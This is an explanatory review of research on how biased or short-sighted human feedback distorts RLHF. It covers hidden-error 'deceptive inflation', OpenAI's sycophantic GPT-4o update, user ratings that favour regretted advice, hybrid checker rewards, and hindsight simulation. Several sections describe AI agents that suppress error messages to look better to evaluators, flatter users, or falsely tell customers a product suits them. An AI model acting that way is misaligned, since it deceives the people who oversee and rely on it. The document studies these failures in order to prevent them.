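Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode trained on delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals. Their position paper doesn't test such a mode. Delayed outcomes would bring back the credit assignment problem, since training would have to identify which of many replies over several weeks had helped.

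Developers also can't find the error by checking raters against each other, a common form of quality control. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. If they are all in a hurry, they may all favour the answer that looks finished at a glance. Their agreement then makes the data look reliable, much as five identical labels from Evaluator 1 led Advise to give the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

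### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Evaluators can misjudge what an agent has already done, as well as what will follow from it. An agent that works with files and websites does many things its user never sees, so the user may approve of a result that isn't what it seems. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in this situation.

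In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward. Installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to its command. The evaluator would dislike this if she knew, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r. Rewards are not discounted.

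Suppose r is 1 and the CUDA installation works half the time. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. If the evaluator thinks the two explanations are equally likely, her estimate for such a log is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

| What happened | CUDA in the log | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
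| CUDA failed openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

An agent that logs everything earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average, and the evaluator sees the same average. An agent that suppresses errors earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but to the evaluator it appears to earn 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF trains the agent to maximize the reward the evaluator perceives, so the agent learns to suppress errors.

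A little more suspicion wouldn't help. If p is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log says nothing about CUDA, her estimate for that log is 1 − p(5 + r). Hiding looks better than failing openly whenever this is above −4, which means

p < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 1, the threshold is 83 per cent. An evaluator who is 80 per cent sure the agent is hiding a failure still rewards the agent for hiding it, because the result is worth much more than an open failure if the innocent explanation is true.

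Her belief may be reasonable at first, since many agents may stop after installing the driver before they are trained. But once the agent always attempts CUDA and always suppresses errors, a log without CUDA always means a failure. The correct estimate is then −5, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback regardless of what she could see. They consider this unrealistic. The agent's behaviour changes during training, and the evaluator's beliefs may lag behind.

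An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different harm, because the agent may choose a worse action to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best choice is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but the evaluator values stopping at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. The evaluator correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so the agent makes the attempt and loses 3.5 units of return compared with stopping.

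Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the agent gains by making the evaluator overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up too much reward to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to any policy that is best but doesn't look it.

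Lang and colleagues tested whether a program could correct for what the evaluator can't see. They ran four small simulations and gave the program the evaluator's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers considered one of those successes luck. It failed in the case worked through above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the program can't learn from the evaluator's choices how much she values each kind of installation separately. A learned reward that strongly favours suppression fits her feedback as well as the true one.

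A checkable reward would help more than a better model of the evaluator. A program that tried to run something on CUDA would detect the failure whatever the log contained. Hiding error messages would then not raise the agent's reward, though it would not lower it either unless the program also checked for suppressed messages.

### A thumbs-up signal and GPT-4o

Companies often combine several imperfect signals, and in April 2025 one such combination failed publicly. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

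OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains model updates. Several reward signals score the model's responses, and their relative weights shape its final behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Since several things changed at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the user ratings.

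OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how adding the thumbs signal can make things worse. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the correction leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery leads by 0.2. Flattery scores higher whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. Evaluator 1's approval ruined the final policy under plain addition in the same way, but it outweighed the true task reward, whereas OpenAI's primary signal was presumably only a better approximation than the thumbs signal.

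The direction of the new signal's errors mattered as much as its weight. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal was informative in many conversations. More ratings would have averaged out random errors. But users tended to overrate agreeable responses, and the primary signal was meant to keep the model from becoming too agreeable. Because the new signal's errors consistently weakened that safeguard, it could do harm even if it was right most of the time.

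The tests before the release had the same weakness. Users in small trials seemed to like the new model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used in release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the signals from users were positive. Those signals reflected the same kind of short-term approval that had helped cause the problem, so they were unlikely to expose it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

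*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment with a chatbot whose users could leave a "love" reaction on a message. Its developers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, added it to their other rewards at a moderate or a high weight, and compared both versions with one that left it out. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The chatbot received more love reactions as the weight increased, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily, particularly at the highest weight.

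### What users approve of, and what they regret

Ratings from deployed chatbots give some idea of how far approval and outcomes diverge. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

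To measure users' opinions, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Ratings followed a different pattern when a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to partners or relatives, and came back to say they regretted it. "I should have listened to my own intuition," one wrote. Conversations with signs of such actions, or of users adopting Claude's moral judgements, had far fewer thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs still had more. In the examples that the researchers examined, most of these users kept their false beliefs, even when they had acted on them and lost money or relationships.

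This is suggestive evidence that people approve of help they later regret, but it doesn't track individuals from approval to regret, so the people who rated risky conversations highly may not be the ones who came back unhappy. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The contrast between regretted actions and persistent false beliefs still matters for whether ratings made after the event would be more accurate, the subject of the next section, because seeing an outcome can correct a judgement only if the person recognises the outcome as bad.

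Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a trained reward model favours the same kinds of responses as users do. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into unhealthy influence, such as a request for a verdict on a partner. For each prompt they generated 32 responses and used a reward model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The share of harmful responses among those picked changed little as the samples grew. The reward model was thus less biased towards harmful responses than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't protect against them either.

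### Letting the checker set the order

In mathematics and programming, a checker can run tests on code or compare a final answer with a reference answer, giving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. That reward stays the same even if a person thinks a correct solution looks unpromising. But it doesn't measure how close a wrong answer was to being right, and the checker sometimes rejects right answers because of their format.

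In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured how often checkers and a reward model rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. They used 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best checker accepted 68 per cent of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A very strict checker accepted only 10 per cent of the correct answers. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92 per cent of the correct answers and 46 per cent of the wrong ones.

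Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), lets the checker decide which answers rank higher and uses the reward model only to rank answers that the checker treats alike. The language model writes several answers to a problem, and the program splits them into accepted and rejected groups. Within each group it computes

position = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

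where the scores come from the reward model. It then sets

reward for a rejected answer = −d + 2d × position

reward for an accepted answer = 1 − d + 2d × position

With d at 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the reward model scores two accepted answers 2 and 6, and two rejected answers 1 and 9. The accepted answers then get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones get −0.05 and 0.05. The rejected answer with a score of 9, the highest of the four, still gets a reward 0.9 lower than the accepted answer with a score of 2.

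The small differences matter because the training algorithm compares the answers to one problem with each other and makes the better ones more likely. With the checker alone, if every answer is rejected, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. With HERO, the rewards still differ, so the model can learn from them. HERO also multiplies the rewards by a larger weight on problems where the reward model's scores vary widely, since these tend to be harder.

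Tao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 2,000 problems in each condition. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four test sets that are easy to check and two that are hard to check. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check sets and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Test sets | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
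|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, though it beat the reward model by less than two points on the easy sets when all the training problems were hard to check. Training on those problems with the checker alone made the model slightly worse on the easy sets. Using a reward model ten times the size made little difference, so the gains seem to come from how HERO combines the signals.

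Adding the two rewards worked much less well. Tao and colleagues gave the checker 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the weight, and results on the easy sets ranged from 55.9 to 58.7, about the same as with the checker alone. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard test sets, adding the rewards reached at most 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the checker alone and 73.2 for HERO.

Training with the reward model alone could also make the language model's accuracy collapse. When Tao and colleagues did this on problems that are hard to check, the average score from the reward model rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps. Over the same period, accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent, and it was close to zero by step 150. The figures in the table presumably come from before the collapse. On easily checked problems, accuracy rose to about 80 per cent and stayed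 there.

HERO's protection against a biased evaluator depends on the return the checker requires. Suppose the checker accepts any run of the three-action task with a return of at least 3, and Evaluator 1's estimates replace the reward model. "Long" then gets 0.95, "short" gets 0.05 and "lure" gets −0.05. However strongly she prefers "short", its reward can't rise above 0.05, whereas under plain addition her preference always prevailed if her estimates had a large enough weight. But if the checker accepts any return of at least 2, "short" also passes and gets 1.05, while "long" gets 0.95, so the agent learns her impatient preference for "short".

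The benchmarks don't test for this kind of bias, because the reward model learned from mathematics problems with checkable answers and its mistakes didn't come from people misjudging distant consequences. HERO also can't be used for personal advice, because there is no checker to divide the answers into groups.

### Which errors in a reward do harm

When the checker rejects every answer, HERO pushes the language model towards the rejected answer that seems most promising. That answer may be a step towards a correct one or a dead end. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied when rewarding mediocre answers hinders training, and concluded more generally that some errors in an imperfect reward can help.

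They analyse policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of outputs directly and are the usual choice for language models. In the simplest case, each output y has its own adjustable number, and its probability rises and falls with that number relative to the others. Training changes the number at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the output's current probability and the average runs over everything the model might produce. An output therefore gains quickly if it is good, but also if it is common.

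Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a 1 per cent probability, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a 30 per cent probability, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. Soon the model produces the mediocre output nearly every time. By then the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best output is even rarer, so training increases its logit by almost nothing.

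Now suppose an evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average drops to −0.98, the best output is the only one above it, and probability flows straight there. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be as long as one likes if the best output is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
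| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can settle on the bad output |
| A bad output scores above average but below the best, and is more common than the best | Harmful | Training can stall at the bad output |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong score that is still below the initial average | Usually harmless | The output doesn't attract probability |
| An output that the model almost never produces gets a wrong score | Usually harmless | Rare outputs have little influence on training |
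| A mediocre output scores too low and is more common than the best | Can help | Training doesn't get stuck there |

If each path in the three-action task counts as one output, both invented evaluators make the first kind of error when their estimates are used as the reward, because each scores a worse action above "long". An evaluator who instead underrated "short" would speed up learning. Impatience could speed up learning only in a task where the mediocre option's reward comes late and the best option's comes early, which is the reverse of the usual difficulty.

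Shang and colleagues drew two practical lessons and tested both. The first concerns how developers choose a reward model. Developers normally measure how often it ranks the response that people prefer above the alternatives, which counts every wrong ranking equally. The researchers proposed ignoring a wrong ranking if the inferior responses all score below the language model's current average, since training won't make those responses more likely. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than the old one. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative, so developers can learn little about how a language model will turn out even from a corrected accuracy figure.

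The second lesson is that partial credit can keep a model from learning the harder part of a task. The researchers gave a language model prompts with two extra requirements, for example that the response start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the strict reward taught it both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed. If a model almost never meets both requirements by chance, the strict reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues point to earlier work that solved this problem by starting with partial credit and switching to the strict reward later.

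The theory covers a single prompt, a simple kind of policy, exact calculations instead of random samples, and one reward for each complete output. The model's actions do not affect the situation it faces next. In a long conversation or a task with many steps, however, an early action determines which later ones are possible, so a wrongly low score could keep the model from reaching the states that would show the score was wrong. Shang and colleagues leave the effect of reward errors over longer horizons to future work.

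## Correcting the judgement itself

The methods so far take a person's judgement as it is and limit the harm it can do. Designers can also try to make the judgement more accurate, either by showing people what an action led to before asking for feedback or by estimating the error in the feedback and removing it. Both methods could help in areas such as personal advice, where no task reward exists to outweigh a mistake, but they need some reliable information about outcomes.

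### Judging after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that help people choose what to buy. A customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and that guess depends partly on what the chatbot wrote. Training on such ratings therefore favours chatbots that make customers too optimistic.

The researchers distinguish two estimates of how much the advice helps. If U is the discounted sum of the rewards the customer gets after the conversation, then

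foresight value = average U over the situations the customer considers possible

hindsight value = average U over the situations a simulator considers possible

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) lets the customer make a decision, simulates the result, and only then asks for a judgement. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the customer believes about a product, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way if the simulator never sees the conversation.

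Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the televisions for sale is 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one television is suitable, the customer buys it and expects a value of 1. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and gets a value of 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie.

Suppose the simulator gets the television's resolution wrong 20 per cent of the time. The lie then has an average hindsight value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is lower than the value of honesty. The lie can't change the simulator's error rate, and honesty keeps the higher value as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

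Keeping the simulator separate removes the incentive to mislead the customer, but it doesn't correct a simulator that makes the same mistake every time. If the simulator always credits one brand with features it lacks, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand. A simulator that assigned D a value of 5 would only confirm Evaluator 2's mistake.

Seeing the outcome accurately would correct Evaluator 2's false belief about D. Evaluator 1 has no false belief, so hindsight helps her only if she compares the rewards of the finished episodes, 4 against 2, without discounting for the delay.

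The evaluator also has to see far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if hindsight covers N steps, the estimated difference between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 4, this limit is about 12.6 for 10 steps and 0.19 for 50. In the three-action task, the evaluator needs to see only three steps because the episode then ends.

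### Results with simulated and real customers

During training, the large language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the service. The chatbots were smaller models. Each customer had a requirement and could choose from three products. The chatbot had a list of each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about the features. In each of 10,000 comparisons, the simulated customer visited two shops and chose the one with the better service.

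The table shows results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained with two common algorithms, PPO and DPO. Ratings run from −1 to 1. True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight from the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
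| PPO, hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight from the large model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost completely satisfied, although on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight lowered the ratings but made the true utility positive. The small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one but worked nearly as well, which supports the argument that a simulator needn't be perfect.

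Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another chatbot, Llama-3-8B, with 200 online participants. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The regret rate comes from these returns.

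| Chatbot trained with | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have known that one chatbot was much worse. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

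The 200 participants evaluated finished chatbots and did not supply the feedback used in training. In a separate check, the large model's preferences matched the majority vote of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, but ten shopping scenarios are weak evidence about harder judgements. Each scenario also involved a single purchase, and the researchers told buyers directly whether the product was suitable. The Claude users who kept their false beliefs even after losing money had nobody to give them such direct feedback.

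Hindsight can also miss problems when the simulated outcome is incomplete. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome covered only the product the customer bought, so it didn't show that a cheaper model also met the requirement.

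### AI judges that see the whole episode

AI models also make short-sighted judgements, and hindsight changes those judgements in a similar way. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models score individual actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One of the models was JEV, which answers questions with a choice or a score instead of text.

In one recorded episode, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It first put the mug away cold, then took it out, heated it and put it back. The researchers asked JEV whether each action had helped, and showed it more and more of the episode.

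| Action | Episode up to the action | Plus the immediate result | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

At first JEV scored putting the cold mug away far above the steps that led to heating it. Adding the immediate result made the error worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet, as the task required. Only the later steps showed why the agent had gone to the microwave. With the whole episode visible, the error shrank, but JEV still scored putting the cold mug away above walking to the microwave.

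Across 167 episodes, an action's rank within its episode moved by an average of 1.95 places when JEV was shown the immediate result and by 3.30 places when it was shown the whole episode. These figures don't measure whether the scores became more accurate. To test accuracy, Liu and colleagues compared the scores of actions that completed part of a task with those of actions that changed nothing. When JEV was shown the whole episode and asked whether each action had helped, it scored the useful actions 0.36 higher. The gap was only 0.05 when it was asked whether the task would succeed, because the answer is the same for every action in an episode.

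The researchers then used JEV's scores together with the task reward to train a small language model:

advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × (score − average score)

The outcome advantage compares the result of one attempt with those of other attempts at the same task. The average score covers every action in those attempts. The table shows success rates in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

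| What JEV saw and what the question was | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No JEV scores, task reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Up to the action: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Up to the action: did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole episode: will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole episode: did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The figures for the task reward alone come from an earlier paper, so the comparison between the other four rows is more reliable. In those rows, hindsight improves the results, but only when the judge is asked the right question. JEV completed just 42.9 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge that sees the outcome can teach a task it performs badly.

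The weight of 0.5 stays constant throughout training. When all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, JEV's scores alone determine what the agent learns from that task. An error that hindsight doesn't correct could therefore persist in the final policy.

### Teaching people to look ahead

Designers can also give evaluators the long-term value of what they are judging, or teach them to work it out. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried both with people who compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Some participants learned about the partial return, which counts only the rewards within a clip. Others learned about regret, the sum of the clip's advantages with the sign reversed. Regret is calculated as if the best possible behaviour follows the clip, so it includes consequences that come after the clip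 ends.

In the first experiment, participants saw one of these numbers beside each clip. Their choices fitted that number significantly better than the choices of people who saw no number, although nobody had told them to use it. Rewards learned from their choices also led to nearly optimal behaviour more often for most dataset sizes. But computing regret requires knowing the true reward already, so the researchers treat this as a proof of concept.

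In the second experiment, researchers trained people to calculate partial return or regret themselves, with ten participants in each group. Both kinds of training changed people's choices in the game they had trained on. When they judged clips from a different game, the training in partial return still had an effect, but the training in regret, which requires foresight, didn't. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Untrained participants also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

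### Inferring what a person believes

If people can't see the outcome, a program may still be able to work out why they misjudged it. The randomised trial with the cartoon elf showed that people with the same goal give different feedback when they hold different beliefs. To allow for this, a program has to estimate people's goals and beliefs together.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do so with Bayes' rule:

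P(goals, beliefs, biases | choices) ∝ P(choices | goals, beliefs, biases) × P(goals, beliefs, biases)

In one example, a person walks past a noodle shop that is closed and ends up at a vegetarian café. If the person knew the shop was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether they like noodles. If they thought it was open, they probably wanted noodles most and settled for the café. In that case, a program that assumes everyone knows the opening hours would get the order of preference backwards.

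Evaluator 2's choice of "lure" can mislead a program in the same way. Suppose people choose an action with probability proportional to e^value. Someone who wants the task reward and knows what D is worth would choose "lure" about 7 per cent of the time. A program that assumes his beliefs are correct will therefore need another explanation for his choice, such as that he likes D for its own sake. If being at D were worth 5 to him, he would choose "lure" 73 per cent of the time. An agent that inferred this would keep taking him to D, although he would prefer C if he knew the facts.

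Impatience can also reverse the inferred preference. Evans and colleagues model people who weight a reward d days away by 1 / (1 + d). Such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the delayed $110 is worth only 55 to them. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23, but will switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives. In a test with an invented character who went to a doughnut shop twice and a café once, the program gave a 59 per cent probability that the character preferred the café. A program that did not model this kind of impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts.

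Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, only 54 per cent agreed that the character preferred the café. The character was fictional, so there were no real preferences to check their answers against.

Other researchers have applied the idea to feedback on an agent's behaviour. In 2020, Ze Gong and Yu Zhang proposed a way to infer people's goals and beliefs from their ratings when they misunderstand what a robot's actions lead to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) aims to separate goals from beliefs when people compare clips.

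### Using tasks with a known goal

Evaluator 2's choice alone can't show whether he likes D or is wrong about it, because both explanations predict "lure" equally well. A designer can find out by giving him a task in which the goal is known, for example by paying him exactly the task reward. If he still chooses "lure", he probably has a false belief about D.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this into a general method. They also assume that an action's probability is proportional to e^value, where the value depends on what the person expects the action to do. The reward is known during training, so the program can search for the expectations that make the person's actions most likely. It then uses these expectations to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown.

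One training task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions will do. If the person is trying to reach a single place, a program can explain every action by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, and sometimes also assume that the person's beliefs resemble reality.

Twelve people tested the method by playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It then inferred where each player was trying to go and chose the action that would take the craft there in the actual game. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried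 out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The improvement shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. People who understood the game but reacted too slowly might have played as though the game were slower. The model of their beliefs had at most seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than would be needed for a person's beliefs about the consequences of advice. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same between the known tasks and the new one, but practising the known tasks could change them and make the estimate out of date.

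### Why choices alone can't separate goals from mistakes

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that the ambiguity in Evaluator 2's choice is general. Without further assumptions, any goal can explain any behaviour when paired with a suitable way of pursuing it. A person who takes "short" may want the task reward and be impatient. They may instead like "short" best and choose perfectly, or like it least and always choose what they like least. More observations can't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same choices.

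Preferring the simplest explanation of people's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because the simplest explanation is often that they want to do exactly what they do and make no mistakes. Some information about what counts as a mistake must therefore come from outside the behaviour.

The methods above don't contradict this result, because each adds such information. Evans and colleagues specify in advance which biases people may have, and Reddy and colleagues supply tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues also tested a method in a simulated grid that estimated goals and beliefs together without known goals. It beat random guessing but did much worse than their method that used known goals.

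*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores a more flexible approach, in which a neural network learns how a person plans instead of relying on a fixed list of biases. The experiments used simulated people, some of whom planned perfectly and others with biases, in small grids. The network still needs an initial assumption, such as that people plan almost optimally, because without one it could explain any choice with any goal.

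Another possible assumption is that people's judgement improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who make mistakes at first but approach the best behaviour as they gain experience. If their average loss per step shrinks to zero, a program can learn which action is best by following their latest choice. But it can't always learn the sizes of the rewards. If someone has learned to take "long" every time, the program can tell that "long" is best, but not whether "short" is worth 2 or nothing.

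This theory assumes that people receive the true reward for each action and learn from it. Someone who never sees an action's distant consequences does not receive its true reward, so there is no reason to expect their later judgements to be better than their first.

### Assuming the wrong discount factor

A designer who knows that a person is impatient must still estimate how impatient. Suppose an evaluator's discount factor is 0.89, but a program uses 0.9 for her, the same as the task's. Suppose also that a second version of the three-action task adds 178 to the reward for the first step of "long" and subtracts 200 from the reward for leaving B. For this evaluator the changes cancel, since 178 − 0.89 × 200 = 0, so she makes the same choices in both versions.

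For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the changes add up to 178 − 0.9 × 200 = −2, which makes "long" worth 1.24, less than "short". The evaluator's choices don't show which version of the reward she has in mind, so whatever the program infers will be wrong for one of them. The changes are potential-based shaping with the wrong discount factor. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that even a very small error in the assumed discount factor can, in the worst case, lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

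The worst case in this example occurs only when rewards are extreme. If the designer knows that neither change is larger than 5, mistaking 0.89 for 0.9 can change the value of "long" by at most 0.05. Mistaking Evaluator 1's factor of 0.5 for 0.9 can still change it by 2, which is enough to reverse the choice.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines more typical cases, using simulated people in small environments. Some were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often a move would go wrong. The program that inferred their rewards ignored both biases. Its error was small when a bias barely changed behaviour, and grew as behaviour changed more. Short-sighted people with a very low discount factor strongly preferred a nearby waypoint to the real goal, so the program misjudged what they wanted.

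### Estimating one number for a person's reliability

Many programs avoid modelling particular biases by using a single rationality parameter, β:

P(choice) ∝ e^(β × return)

This β is separate from the weight on human feedback in earlier sections. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is high, they almost always choose the best option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) compared programs that set β to 1 with programs that estimated it from feedback on tasks with known rewards.

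Evaluator 1 shows what a better estimate can achieve. If she compares "short" with "long", a program using the true reward predicts that she will choose "short" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(1.24β)). That is 0.2 per cent if β is 5, 22 per cent if it is 1, and 47 per cent if it is 0.1. Her choice of "short" is therefore strong evidence against the true reward when β is high, but almost no evidence when β is 0.1. A low β limits the harm, but no positive β makes her choice evidence for "long".

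In simulations with short-sighted people, estimating β led to better results than setting it to 1. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate how likely good outcomes are. Ghosal and colleagues represent their beliefs as

believed probability ∝ true probability × e^(τ × value of the outcome)

If two outcomes worth 1 and 0 are equally likely and τ is 2, an optimist gives the better one a probability of 88 per cent. The value of β that best fitted optimists varied from one goal to another, so estimates from known tasks predicted it poorly for new ones. When the optimism was extreme, no reward explained their behaviour well. Even for short-sighted people, a program given the exact bias often did much better than one that only estimated β.

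In a small study, seven people also found it difficult to demonstrate the task to the program, because the controls were slippery, but easy to compare two routes. Estimating β improved what the program learned from their demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons. When a designer can't estimate β well, the researchers recommend guessing too low, since overestimating people's reliability makes the program too confident in what it infers from their mistakes.

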